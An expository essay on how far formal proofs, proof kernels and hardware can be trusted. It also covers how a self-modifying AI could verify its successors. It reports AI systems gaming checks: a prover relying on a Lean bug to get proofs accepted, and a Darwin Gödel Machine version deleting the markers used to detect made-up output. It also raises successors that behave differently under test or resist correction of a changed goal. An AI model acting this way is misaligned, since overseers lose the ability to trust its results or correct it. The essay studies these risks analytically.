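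Some AI systems have already benefited from such loopholes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success although no complete proof had passed the kernel. At least three benchmark proofs claimed by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which was outside the kernel. The prover could have come to use it without recognizing it as a bug, because training that rewards every accepted proof reinforces whatever gets proofs accepted.

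### The software under the kernel

A correct kernel can still give wrong answers if other software translates or runs it incorrectly. Lean's September release rejects old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, by default because their bugs could lead to unsound results in rare cases. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test of a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The 105 million test runs revealed no memory faults in the verified code, but they did reveal one in the Lean runtime, the support software that every Lean program uses.

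Users can also choose to trust more software than they need to. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by compiling and running a program, which is faster than having the kernel work through the steps. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that anyone who relies on it has to trust the whole compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of False. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove, and Lean marked it as correct. The kernel had no bug, but the "proof" exploited a low-level function for cutting up text, whose compiled version did not match its logical definition.

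*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, concludes from such cases that machine checking leads to an endless regress. It cites Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that someone can alter a compiler to insert a hidden flaw into other programs, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code. Trusting a proof in Lean therefore requires trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and so on. This is true, but it doesn't imply that the doubt is large. A formal proof is a certificate, so someone else can check it with a kernel written in another programming language, on another operating system. A false proof would then pass both checks only if a hidden flaw affected both in the same way. The polemic also treats the Collatz episode as a disaster for mathematics, although Gopinathan isolated the trick within three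 days of Kumar publishing the proof.

Hardware errors add little uncertainty. For a one-minute check on an ordinary server, the earlier estimate of the chance that they would cause a false acceptance was between 10^-11 and 2 × 10^-8.

### Does the statement mean what its author intended?

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers because subtraction stops at zero, and division by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can prove a theorem that looks like a famous result but is much weaker.

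*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted library of theorems in statistics, reports three wrongly formalised statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which works only if the curve keeps rising or keeps falling. The AI agent kept failing to prove these statements and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proofs, until a human found counterexamples. False statements like these are less dangerous than true statements that differ from the intended ones, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement but can accept a proof of a true one.

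When Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether stronger guarantees of soundness would make a practical difference, Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug. He had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He wrote this before AI systems began to search for bugs, but it still seems right for proofs by honest people. Nobody has measured how often formal statements differ from what their authors meant. Even if only one in 1,000 does, that rate is more than 60 times the rough limit for kernel bugs and 50,000 times the highest estimate for hardware errors.

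Unlike theorems about prime numbers, proofs about software also have the gap that Fetzer described, because they concern a mathematical model of how the program runs (*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, 2026).

The owner can reduce her doubt about the statement by reading it. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, but she also has to read the definitions it depends on, which may fill many pages. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* recommends treating new definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

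### Other kernels and verified kernels

Independent kernels are the most practical defence against soundness bugs. Lean runs a public "arena" where anyone can submit a kernel, and any disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in at least one of them. A tool called Comparator makes it easier to check proofs from untrusted sources this way. It runs the untrusted code in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Other kernels can then check the proof without running any of the prover's own code. Rute (2025) complained that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for a proof by a crank or an AI. Comparator provides much of one, but it cannot protect against a bug in the kernel. The Collatz bug could get past it, and the Lean project warns that some of the other bugs could too, unless the user also runs an external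 checker such as nanoda.

The Collatz proof shows that two kernels can give less protection than they appear to. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, using a different bug in each. If each bug affected one random proof in a million, only one in a trillion would hit both by accident, but Kumar constructed this proof to hit both. Against a capable attacker, the relevant probability is that both kernels have an exploitable bug at the same time. If each has one 10% of the time, independently, that probability is 1%, however rare the inputs that trigger the bugs. Using up-to-date versions helps, since someone had already reported and fixed the bug in nanoda. A second kernel gives no extra protection against bugs in code copied from the first. The kernel lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the code from Lean's.

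*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* mentions two alternatives to an independent checker: keeping the kernel small enough for people to check, and proving the kernel correct. Several projects have pursued such a proof. Candle is a version of HOL Light whose developers, including Kumar, have proved that it accepts only what follows from the rules of its logic. Their proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the kernel's source code or its compiler. Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero with the same aim, as a very small checker with a proof about its own machine code. He also leads lean4lean, an unfinished attempt to verify a kernel for Lean within Lean. Nested types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts missing.

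Verifying the kernel this way moves most of the remaining doubt to the description of the processor, which does not hold for a defective core, and to the proof assistant that checked the proof about the kernel. This is still a great improvement, because a bug in that second assistant would matter only if the proof relied on the bug and the kernel was also faulty.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether these defences will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. He expects training to produce systems that cheat in ways people find hard to spot. Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat and to find more bugs, but he thinks such tricks are fragile. For example, if someone writes the faulty Collatz definition out as ordinary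 source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel.

### How reliable are human referees?

Human checking is a low standard to compare machine checking against. Gwern collects stories of mathematical errors, and in many of them the theorem was true although its proof was wrong. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results he saw were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plainly wrong. When German mathematicians prepared an edition of David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she corrected them all without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

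Some errors last much longer. Mathematicians regarded the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when certain polynomial maps can be reversed, as a theorem after Ott-Heinrich Keller published a proof in 1939. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin showed that none of the known proofs worked.

These are anecdotes, and people remember the striking ones. A mathematician friend of Anders Sandberg thought that only about 1% of papers in the field were seriously flawed. But suppose Boas was right that half of published proofs are wrong, and that 95% of the results with wrong proofs are true anyway. The ceiling formula then puts the doubt about a published theorem at 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. This is far more than the doubt that kernel bugs or hardware add to an honest formal proof. Both kinds of proof also carry the risk of a misleading statement.

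The 95% depends on how mathematicians choose what to prove. They usually work on statements already supported by good evidence, such as examples, analogies or a pattern in earlier results, so a mistake in the proof seldom means that the theorem is false.

### Thirty random rounds or a proof?

The Miller–Rabin primality test raises the question of whether a proof is always safer than a calculation with a known chance of error. Thirty rounds accept a given composite number as prime with probability at most 4^-30, about 9 × 10^-19. Other methods determine whether a number is prime without randomness, but usually take longer.

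Suppose the thirty rounds take a hundredth of a second and a deterministic proof takes an hour. If the risk that the hardware causes a false acceptance grows in proportion to running time, the lower estimate of 10^-11 a minute gives about 1.7 × 10^-15 for the random test and 6 × 10^-10 for the proof. Replacing the test with the proof would remove a risk of 9 × 10^-19 and add one that is hundreds of millions of times larger. On a defective machine, where the fault may appear in any run, the two methods could be about equally unreliable.

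Believing a result only if both the proof and the test succeed cannot make a false acceptance more likely than relying on the test alone. But if the same defective core runs both, adding the proof may barely reduce that likelihood.

Michael Rabin, who turned Gary Miller's method into a randomised test, thought an error probability this small was negligible for practical purposes. The philosopher Don Fallis went further in 1997 and argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, since they accept other methods that are at least as likely to go wrong. Kenny Easwaran answered in 2009 that an ordinary proof is *transferable*, meaning an expert can be convinced by reading it, without trusting its author. Readers of a probabilistic proof have to trust that the author chose the numbers at random and did not pick thirty that gave the desired answer.

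Fallis is right about how confident the person who ran the test should be. Easwaran's point matters to everyone else, and is much like the advantage of a certificate over a verdict. Some deterministic methods produce a certificate of primality that a second computer can check quickly. Thirty rounds of "indeterminate" produce only a list of numbers, so a sceptical reader has to repeat the test with her own random numbers. For primes this disadvantage is small, because repeating the test takes a hundredth of a second.

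The bound of 4^-30 also requires thirty rounds with numbers that an opponent cannot predict. In 2018, Martin Albrecht and colleagues constructed composite numbers that the cryptographic library OpenSSL, in its default configuration, declared prime one time in 16, although its documentation stated an error rate of 2^-80. The library ran only a few rounds, which is enough for random numbers but not for numbers constructed to pass the test.

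### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

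The first problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its internal audit had discovered the problems.

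The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the 722. This is a minimum, because hardly anyone can have read that many papers in a day, though some of the corrections were minor. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

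Human mathematicians can often get away with a wrong proof because they had other reasons to believe the theorem. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the model's questions were very specific, or that its answers went against what experts had believed. Such results have a low prior credence, and if the proof fails, little else supports them.

For results with Lean proofs, a reader can first check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, then run the proof through Lean and at least one independent kernel. The versions should be current, because OpenAI's internal models had found three ways to prove False only weeks before the release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland has also said that people should treat the claim that a single AI agent solved these problems in one attempt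 as unverified until others can replicate it. A reader who has a formal proof and wants to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore that question, because she can check the proof without knowing how the model found it.

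## How sure can an agent be of a successor it has verified?

A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds to pursue the same goal, such as an AI's rewritten version of itself. If an agent switches to a flawed successor, that successor does the checking from then on, so one mistake can make later checks less reliable. The owner of the proof checker doesn't face this risk, because wrongly accepting a theorem doesn't make her machine any worse at checking the next one.

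Some researchers have proposed that such an agent should adopt a rewrite only after proving something good about it. Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program works this way, and Yudkowsky argued for proof as a way to keep an AI's goals stable. Proof is attractive because the agent might rewrite itself many times. A 99.9% success rate is good for engineers' software updates, but an agent with that rate would adopt about a thousand bad versions in a million rewrites.

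### Ten steps or ten billion

Yudkowsky took the idea from chip design. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they can understand (Yudkowsky 2006, a draft of a book chapter). The published chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), describes how engineers check such designs. They use formal proof if a chip has 155 million transistors and can't be patched after it is sold. A person chooses the intermediate results, a complicated program fills in the steps between them, and a simple program checks every step. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could do both the human's part and the machine's when it modified its own code. He added that a formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten.

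He had stated the claim more carefully in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) later quoted. There he makes it conditional on the system being consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. He says that a long formal proof has "no independent sources of failure", but not that it gives certainty, since the system might be inconsistent.

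As a matter of logic, doubt does not build up over the steps of a valid formal proof as it does in informal reasoning. If a person reasons informally through 10,000 steps, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. In a valid formal proof, every line is true if the axioms are, so the chance that any line is false is no greater than the chance that an axiom is false. Adams and Levine's bound adds up only the doubts about an argument's premises, so the steps of a valid proof add nothing to it.

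A consistent system can still prove falsehoods, so consistency is not quite the right condition. Gödel's work implies that if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when someone adds the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". But consistency is enough for claims of the form "this program will never do X". If the program ever did X, the system could prove it by following the program to that point, contradicting its own proof that X never happens. Many safety claims have this form, but "the successor will achieve its goal" usually does not.

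The claim about length also leaves out possible errors by the machine that checks the proof. At a million steps a second, checking ten steps takes ten microseconds and checking ten billion takes nearly three hours. At ByteDance's rate of 510 silent errors per billion hours, the chance of a silent error during the check is about 10^-15 for the ten-step proof and about 10^-6 for the ten-billion-step proof.

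A proof of ten billion lines is not a billion times less trustworthy than a proof of ten. Suppose one line is invalid. A momentary fault that affects only the line being checked can make the checker accept the proof only if it occurs at the invalid line, and the chance of this is the same however long the proof is. If several lines are invalid, the checker has to miss them all. For faults of this kind, Yudkowsky's claim holds for the physical check as well as for the abstract proof.

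Faults that persist can make a longer proof riskier to check. If a flipped bit makes the checker accept everything from then on, a longer proof gives the flip more time to happen before the checker reaches the invalid line. The owner can limit this danger by reloading the checker from a clean copy after every million steps, so a damaged copy never runs for more than a second. Reloading would not help if the processor core were defective.

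### A million rewrites

Each rewrite requires a new approval, so errors of execution can build up from one generation to the next. If each generation has a chance *e* of adopting a bad successor without noticing, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* rewrites is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

Over a million rewrites, the chance of at least one error is 63% if *e* is one in a million and 0.1% if *e* is one in a billion.

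The value of *e* depends on the candidates as well as the checker. If one candidate in a thousand is bad, and the checker accepts one in a million of the bad ones, *e* is about one in a billion. The agent therefore gains as much from proposing better rewrites as from checking them better.

The agent might also become more reliable as it improves. If every generation halves its error, the total never reaches twice the first term, even over an infinite number of rewrites, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. Slower improvement can work almost as well:

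| Chance of an undetected error in the *n*th rewrite | Chance of at least one error in a million rewrites |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 every time | 63% |
| 10^-9 every time | 0.1% |
| 10^-6 at first, then halving every time | 0.0002% |
| 10^-6 divided by *n*² | 0.00016% |
| 10^-6 divided by *n* | 0.0014% |
| 10^-6 at first, then halving until it reaches 10^-8 | 1% |

Halving the error at every rewrite takes far more hardware than this result requires. Suppose the agent improves its checks by adding computers, each of which independently accepts a bad candidate once in a million times, and it accepts a candidate only if all of them do. To keep halving its error, it would need one more computer about every 20 rewrites, or some 50,000 by the millionth. If it instead divided its initial error by *n*² at the *n*th rewrite, it would need an error of 10^-18 at the millionth, which three computers can provide.

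Both plans assume that the computers fail independently. The last row of the table shows what happens if common-cause failures keep the risk per generation from falling below one in 100 million. The first few generations add little to the total risk, and the other million or so together add 1%. This assumes that a shared cause can arise anew in every generation, as when each new batch of processors may have its own design flaw. A false axiom, by contrast, is either there from the start or not, so if the chance that the axioms are false is one in a million, this adds at most one in a million to the risk of the whole chain, however long it is.

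Real failures are not independent, which makes the chain safer than the formula implies. The upper estimate for a one-minute check, a false acceptance rate of 2 × 10^-8, assumed that one machine in 1,000 was defective. Suppose the agent meets one bad candidate in every generation. If it moved to a new, randomly chosen machine for each check, the chance of at least one false acceptance in a million checks would be about 2%. If it stayed on one machine, the chance would be about 0.1%, because a defective machine would almost certainly fail at some point, but the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on one. (Both figures ignore the rarer faults of healthy machines.) A chain of rewrites needs every check to work, so for a given average error rate it is safer if failures occur together. Shared causes of failure are harmful when several computers check the same statement, because there one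 working check is enough to catch an error.

Another objection is that later versions might repair an error. Suppose a faulty version has a 1% chance in each generation of being found out and replaced with a sound one. Then, with *e* at one in a million, the chance that the current version is faulty settles at

*e*/(*e* + 0.01) ≈ 10^-4

So although the chain will probably contain a faulty version somewhere, any particular version is very likely to be sound.

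Whether a faulty successor will repair itself depends on the error. A successor that has the right goal but a slow search procedure has reason to fix the procedure. If the error changed its goal, the successor has no reason to change it back and may try to prevent others from doing so. If the error damaged its checker, the successor may approve even worse versions. In those two cases, something outside the successor, such as an older version running on separate hardware, has to make the repair before the successor does something irreversible.

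### The Löbian obstacle

So far the agent has needed only a correct proof about its successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) showed that the proof it needs does not exist in the most natural version of the plan.

The name "tiling" comes from the way identical tiles repeat across a floor. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a current research project, a set of properties tiles if agents with those properties will never modify themselves or their successors in ways that change those properties. For example, a desire to preserve life might tile if an agent with that desire would only build successors that share it.

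Take an agent that reasons in a formal theory T and performs an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because the successor may be cleverer or may learn things that the parent does not know. Yudkowsky's chapter compares this to playing chess against a stronger opponent, whose individual moves are hard to predict although the eventual win is not. The parent therefore has to reason in general terms:

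1. The successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any action that the successor performs will achieve the goal.

The parent needs to prove all of this in T, and it gets stuck on the statement that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory of this kind proves "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then it can already prove φ. (Here "I" stands for the theory itself.)

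The reason is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add to T the assumption that φ is false, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T proves φ exactly when the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

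So the parent can trust the successor's future proof of a statement only if the parent can already prove that statement itself. It would have to check every decision in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a cleverer successor. The reference page *Tiling Agents* describes this problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, as the inability of agents with the same axioms to trust each other, where trust means a formal proof that the other agent's conclusions will be true. Restricting the successor to claims of the form "this will never do X" does not help. If T could prove that all its theorems of this form were true, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and would thereby prove its own consistency.

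A parent can get around the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. Adding the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to a theory T gives a stronger theory, T1, and an agent that reasons in T1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. Repeating the step a hundred times gives T100, and an agent that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, and so on down to T. After a hundred rewrites, the agent reasons in T and cannot approve another version of itself. Each version can also prove less than its parent, whereas a self-improving agent wants its successors to prove more.

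The parent can also keep its own checker running, and the checker can allow each of the successor's actions only if the successor submits a valid proof for it. Löb's theorem causes no trouble here, because the parent has each proof and can draw the conclusion directly, whereas trusting the successor means accepting its verdicts on proofs that the parent will never see. The drawback is that the agent can never replace its checker or its axioms, and the successor must put every decision into a form that the old checker can verify.

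Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, but they think the deeper problem of how a coherent agent should regard its own reasoning has been only partly addressed.

### When the successor runs on a real computer

The parent's argument starts from the claim that the successor will act only on what it has proved. The parent infers this from the successor's program, and the basic model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* treats it as certain. But as Fetzer pointed out, a proof about an algorithm does not guarantee what a machine will do. A silent error could make the successor act without a proof, or treat "rejected" as "accepted". The claim is therefore only very probable, so the parent cannot validly derive from it that the goal will be achieved.

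An agent that required proof of success before acting could therefore never build a successor. It could do little else either, since even moving a robot arm depends on circuits that may fail. This requirement makes no exception for small risks, so a fault rate of one in a billion would stop the agent just as a rate of one in two would.

The designers could relax the rule and let the agent act if it can prove that the probability of success is at least 99.9%. Such a proof is possible in principle because an agent with a model of hardware failure can prove theorems about probabilities. But suppose the successor uses the same rule and has one chance in a billion of a serious fault. In the worst case, its actions succeed with a probability of 0.999 × (1 − 10^-9), which is just below 99.9%, so the original agent cannot approve it.

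The parent could approve a successor with a slightly stricter threshold, but that successor would need a still stricter one for its own successor. If *h* is the chance of a fault in each generation, the threshold after *n* generations must be at least

0.999/(1 − *h*)^*n*

With *h* at one in a billion, this reaches 100% after about a million generations, and the agent then cannot approve more successors. The chain of theories from T100 down to T ran out in a similar way, but for a different reason.

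An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this problem because it has no threshold to pass on. It weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. A one-in-a-billion chance of a fault in the successor will seldom change which option is best, especially if the parent's own hardware is no more reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their model to uncertain environments and expected utility, but they called the extension very crude and left open what basic rule such an agent should use to approve its successors.

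Perfect hardware would leave the Löbian obstacle in place, since Löb's theorem concerns only what follows from T's axioms, and a complete solution to the obstacle would not prevent bit flips. The obstacle is also no reason for the parent to doubt the successor. T may be free of errors and every proof the successor finds may be correct, yet the parent will still be unable to prove this. The fault rate, by contrast, is a real chance that something will go wrong, and engineers can measure and reduce it.

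### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but an agent can be very confident of something it cannot prove. For example, few mathematicians doubt that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, although arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this gap in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), whose title refers to reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their decisions on formal proofs, but they studied agents that do because proof was the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms, without predicting each of its decisions. Standard expected utility theory does not supply such a model, because it assumes that the agent can work out the consequences of every option, including what the successor will decide.

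*Logical Induction* made some progress with an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own future credences. Given the assumption that its credence in a statement will be above 90% at some later time, the algorithm now assigns that statement a credence of about 90% or more. This result is approximate, and the approximation improves the longer the algorithm runs. The algorithm's trust in itself resembles the trust that the parent needed, but with high credence in place of proof.

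Anyone who relies on these credences still has to allow for hardware faults. If there is one chance in a million that a fault has replaced a later credence with an arbitrary number, a reported 90% justifies slightly less than 90%. For a reported credence of 0.999999999 the correction is much more important. If a quarter of all faults produced reports this high, and half of the statements concerned were false, the doubt from faults alone could be about 10^-7, a hundred times the reported doubt. (A quarter of one in a million, halved, is 1.25 × 10^-7.)

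*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it received its evidence. This can help with self-modification, because an agent that would later want to depart from its original policy has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent that.

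The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* build on this work by dropping the assumption that the agent knows exactly what its future self will choose. According to the notes, if the agent's prediction is wrong by at most ε in expected utility, the error adds at most ε to the final result. The agent stops preferring self-modification altogether only if ε shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The bound must also hold for every modification the agent might make, because a modification can change what the agent observes later.

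A hardware fault can make the future self depart from the prediction, and learning cannot reduce that part of the error to zero. But adding a small ε to the error does little damage. If each rewrite has a 10^-9 probability of a fault, and a fault reduces utility by at most 1 unit, the expected loss is at most 10^-9 units from one rewrite and a thousandth of a unit from a million.

An agent that reasons this way can treat doubts about its theory and its hardware as ordinary probabilities. If every version uses T, the doubt about T counts only once, like the doubt about the axioms, while the doubt about hardware grows with every rewrite. Yudkowsky's point about the steps of a proof therefore also applies to the theory shared by a series of agents, but not to their hardware.

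### What a proof of friendliness would be worth

In the 2013 post for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that no proof can guarantee that an AI is friendly, in reply to critics who have often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI. The formal definition of friendliness may leave out something people care about, and the proof itself may contain a mistake. He argued that proofs are still worth having because, other things being equal, they justify more confidence than people could have without them.

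His examples come from cryptography, where "provably secure" is a technical term that means less than it seems to. In 1979 Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor large numbers. Factoring seems to be hard, but nobody has proved that it is. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, which the proof did not cover. Other attackers have worked out secret keys from a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off. Security proofs usually don't cover these attacks, since they describe the calculation and not the device that performs it.

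A self-modifying agent probably faces more risk from a wrong definition of its goal than from hardware errors. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the definition is wrong equals the total hardware risk from a million rewrites at one in a billion each. One in a thousand also seems optimistic for friendliness. According to MIRI's post, friendliness is likely to be much harder to specify than security or safety, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Even a perfect chain of proofs would not correct a wrong definition, so every successor would inherit it.

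The post also includes a slogan that a complex system of this kind might work if its designers prove it correct, but if they don't, "it definitely won't work". The first half is consistent with the rest of the post. The second half treats failure as certain, which nobody had proved, even though the post rejects claims that success is certain. In a more moderate note to the slogan, Muehlhauser says that designers may not have to verify the whole system, and suggests that they could build only the top layer of control in a way that allows proof.

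### Tests in place of proofs

Recent self-improving systems mostly do without proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, drops the requirement that made Schmidhuber's Gödel machine impractical, a proof that each rewrite is useful. Their program is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new version on programming problems and adds working versions to an archive from which later ones descend. Its score on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. In one experiment the researchers rewarded versions for not making up the output of their tools, and one version got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up output.

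Testing leaves a much larger chance of error per generation than a correct proof does. Suppose 1% of new versions have a harmful flaw that appears in one situation in a thousand. Then 500 random tests will miss such a flaw about 61% of the time, since 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61. About 0.6% of the versions that pass will have the flaw, and over 80 rewrites the chance of adopting at least one flawed version is about 39%. About 20,700 tests would reduce the chance of missing the flaw to one in a billion, if the tests resemble real use. A flawed version that can tell when it is being tested could pass any number of tests.

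Tests, unlike proofs, exercise the whole system. Although a test covers only one input and a proof can cover every possible input, the test runs the real program on a real processor, so it may reveal problems that no proof covers, such as a defective core or a mistaken assumption about memory.

AI may also make proofs easy enough to produce that more systems can use them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that it is a needle. He says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. The share of existing programs that AI could prove correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof from a specification supplied by people, it succeeded 27% of the time in Lean and 44% in Rust. The checker rejects failed attempts and the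 AI can try again, so these low figures are not error rates. A failed attempt mostly wastes computer time, whereas a bad version that passes its tests may go on to choose the next version.
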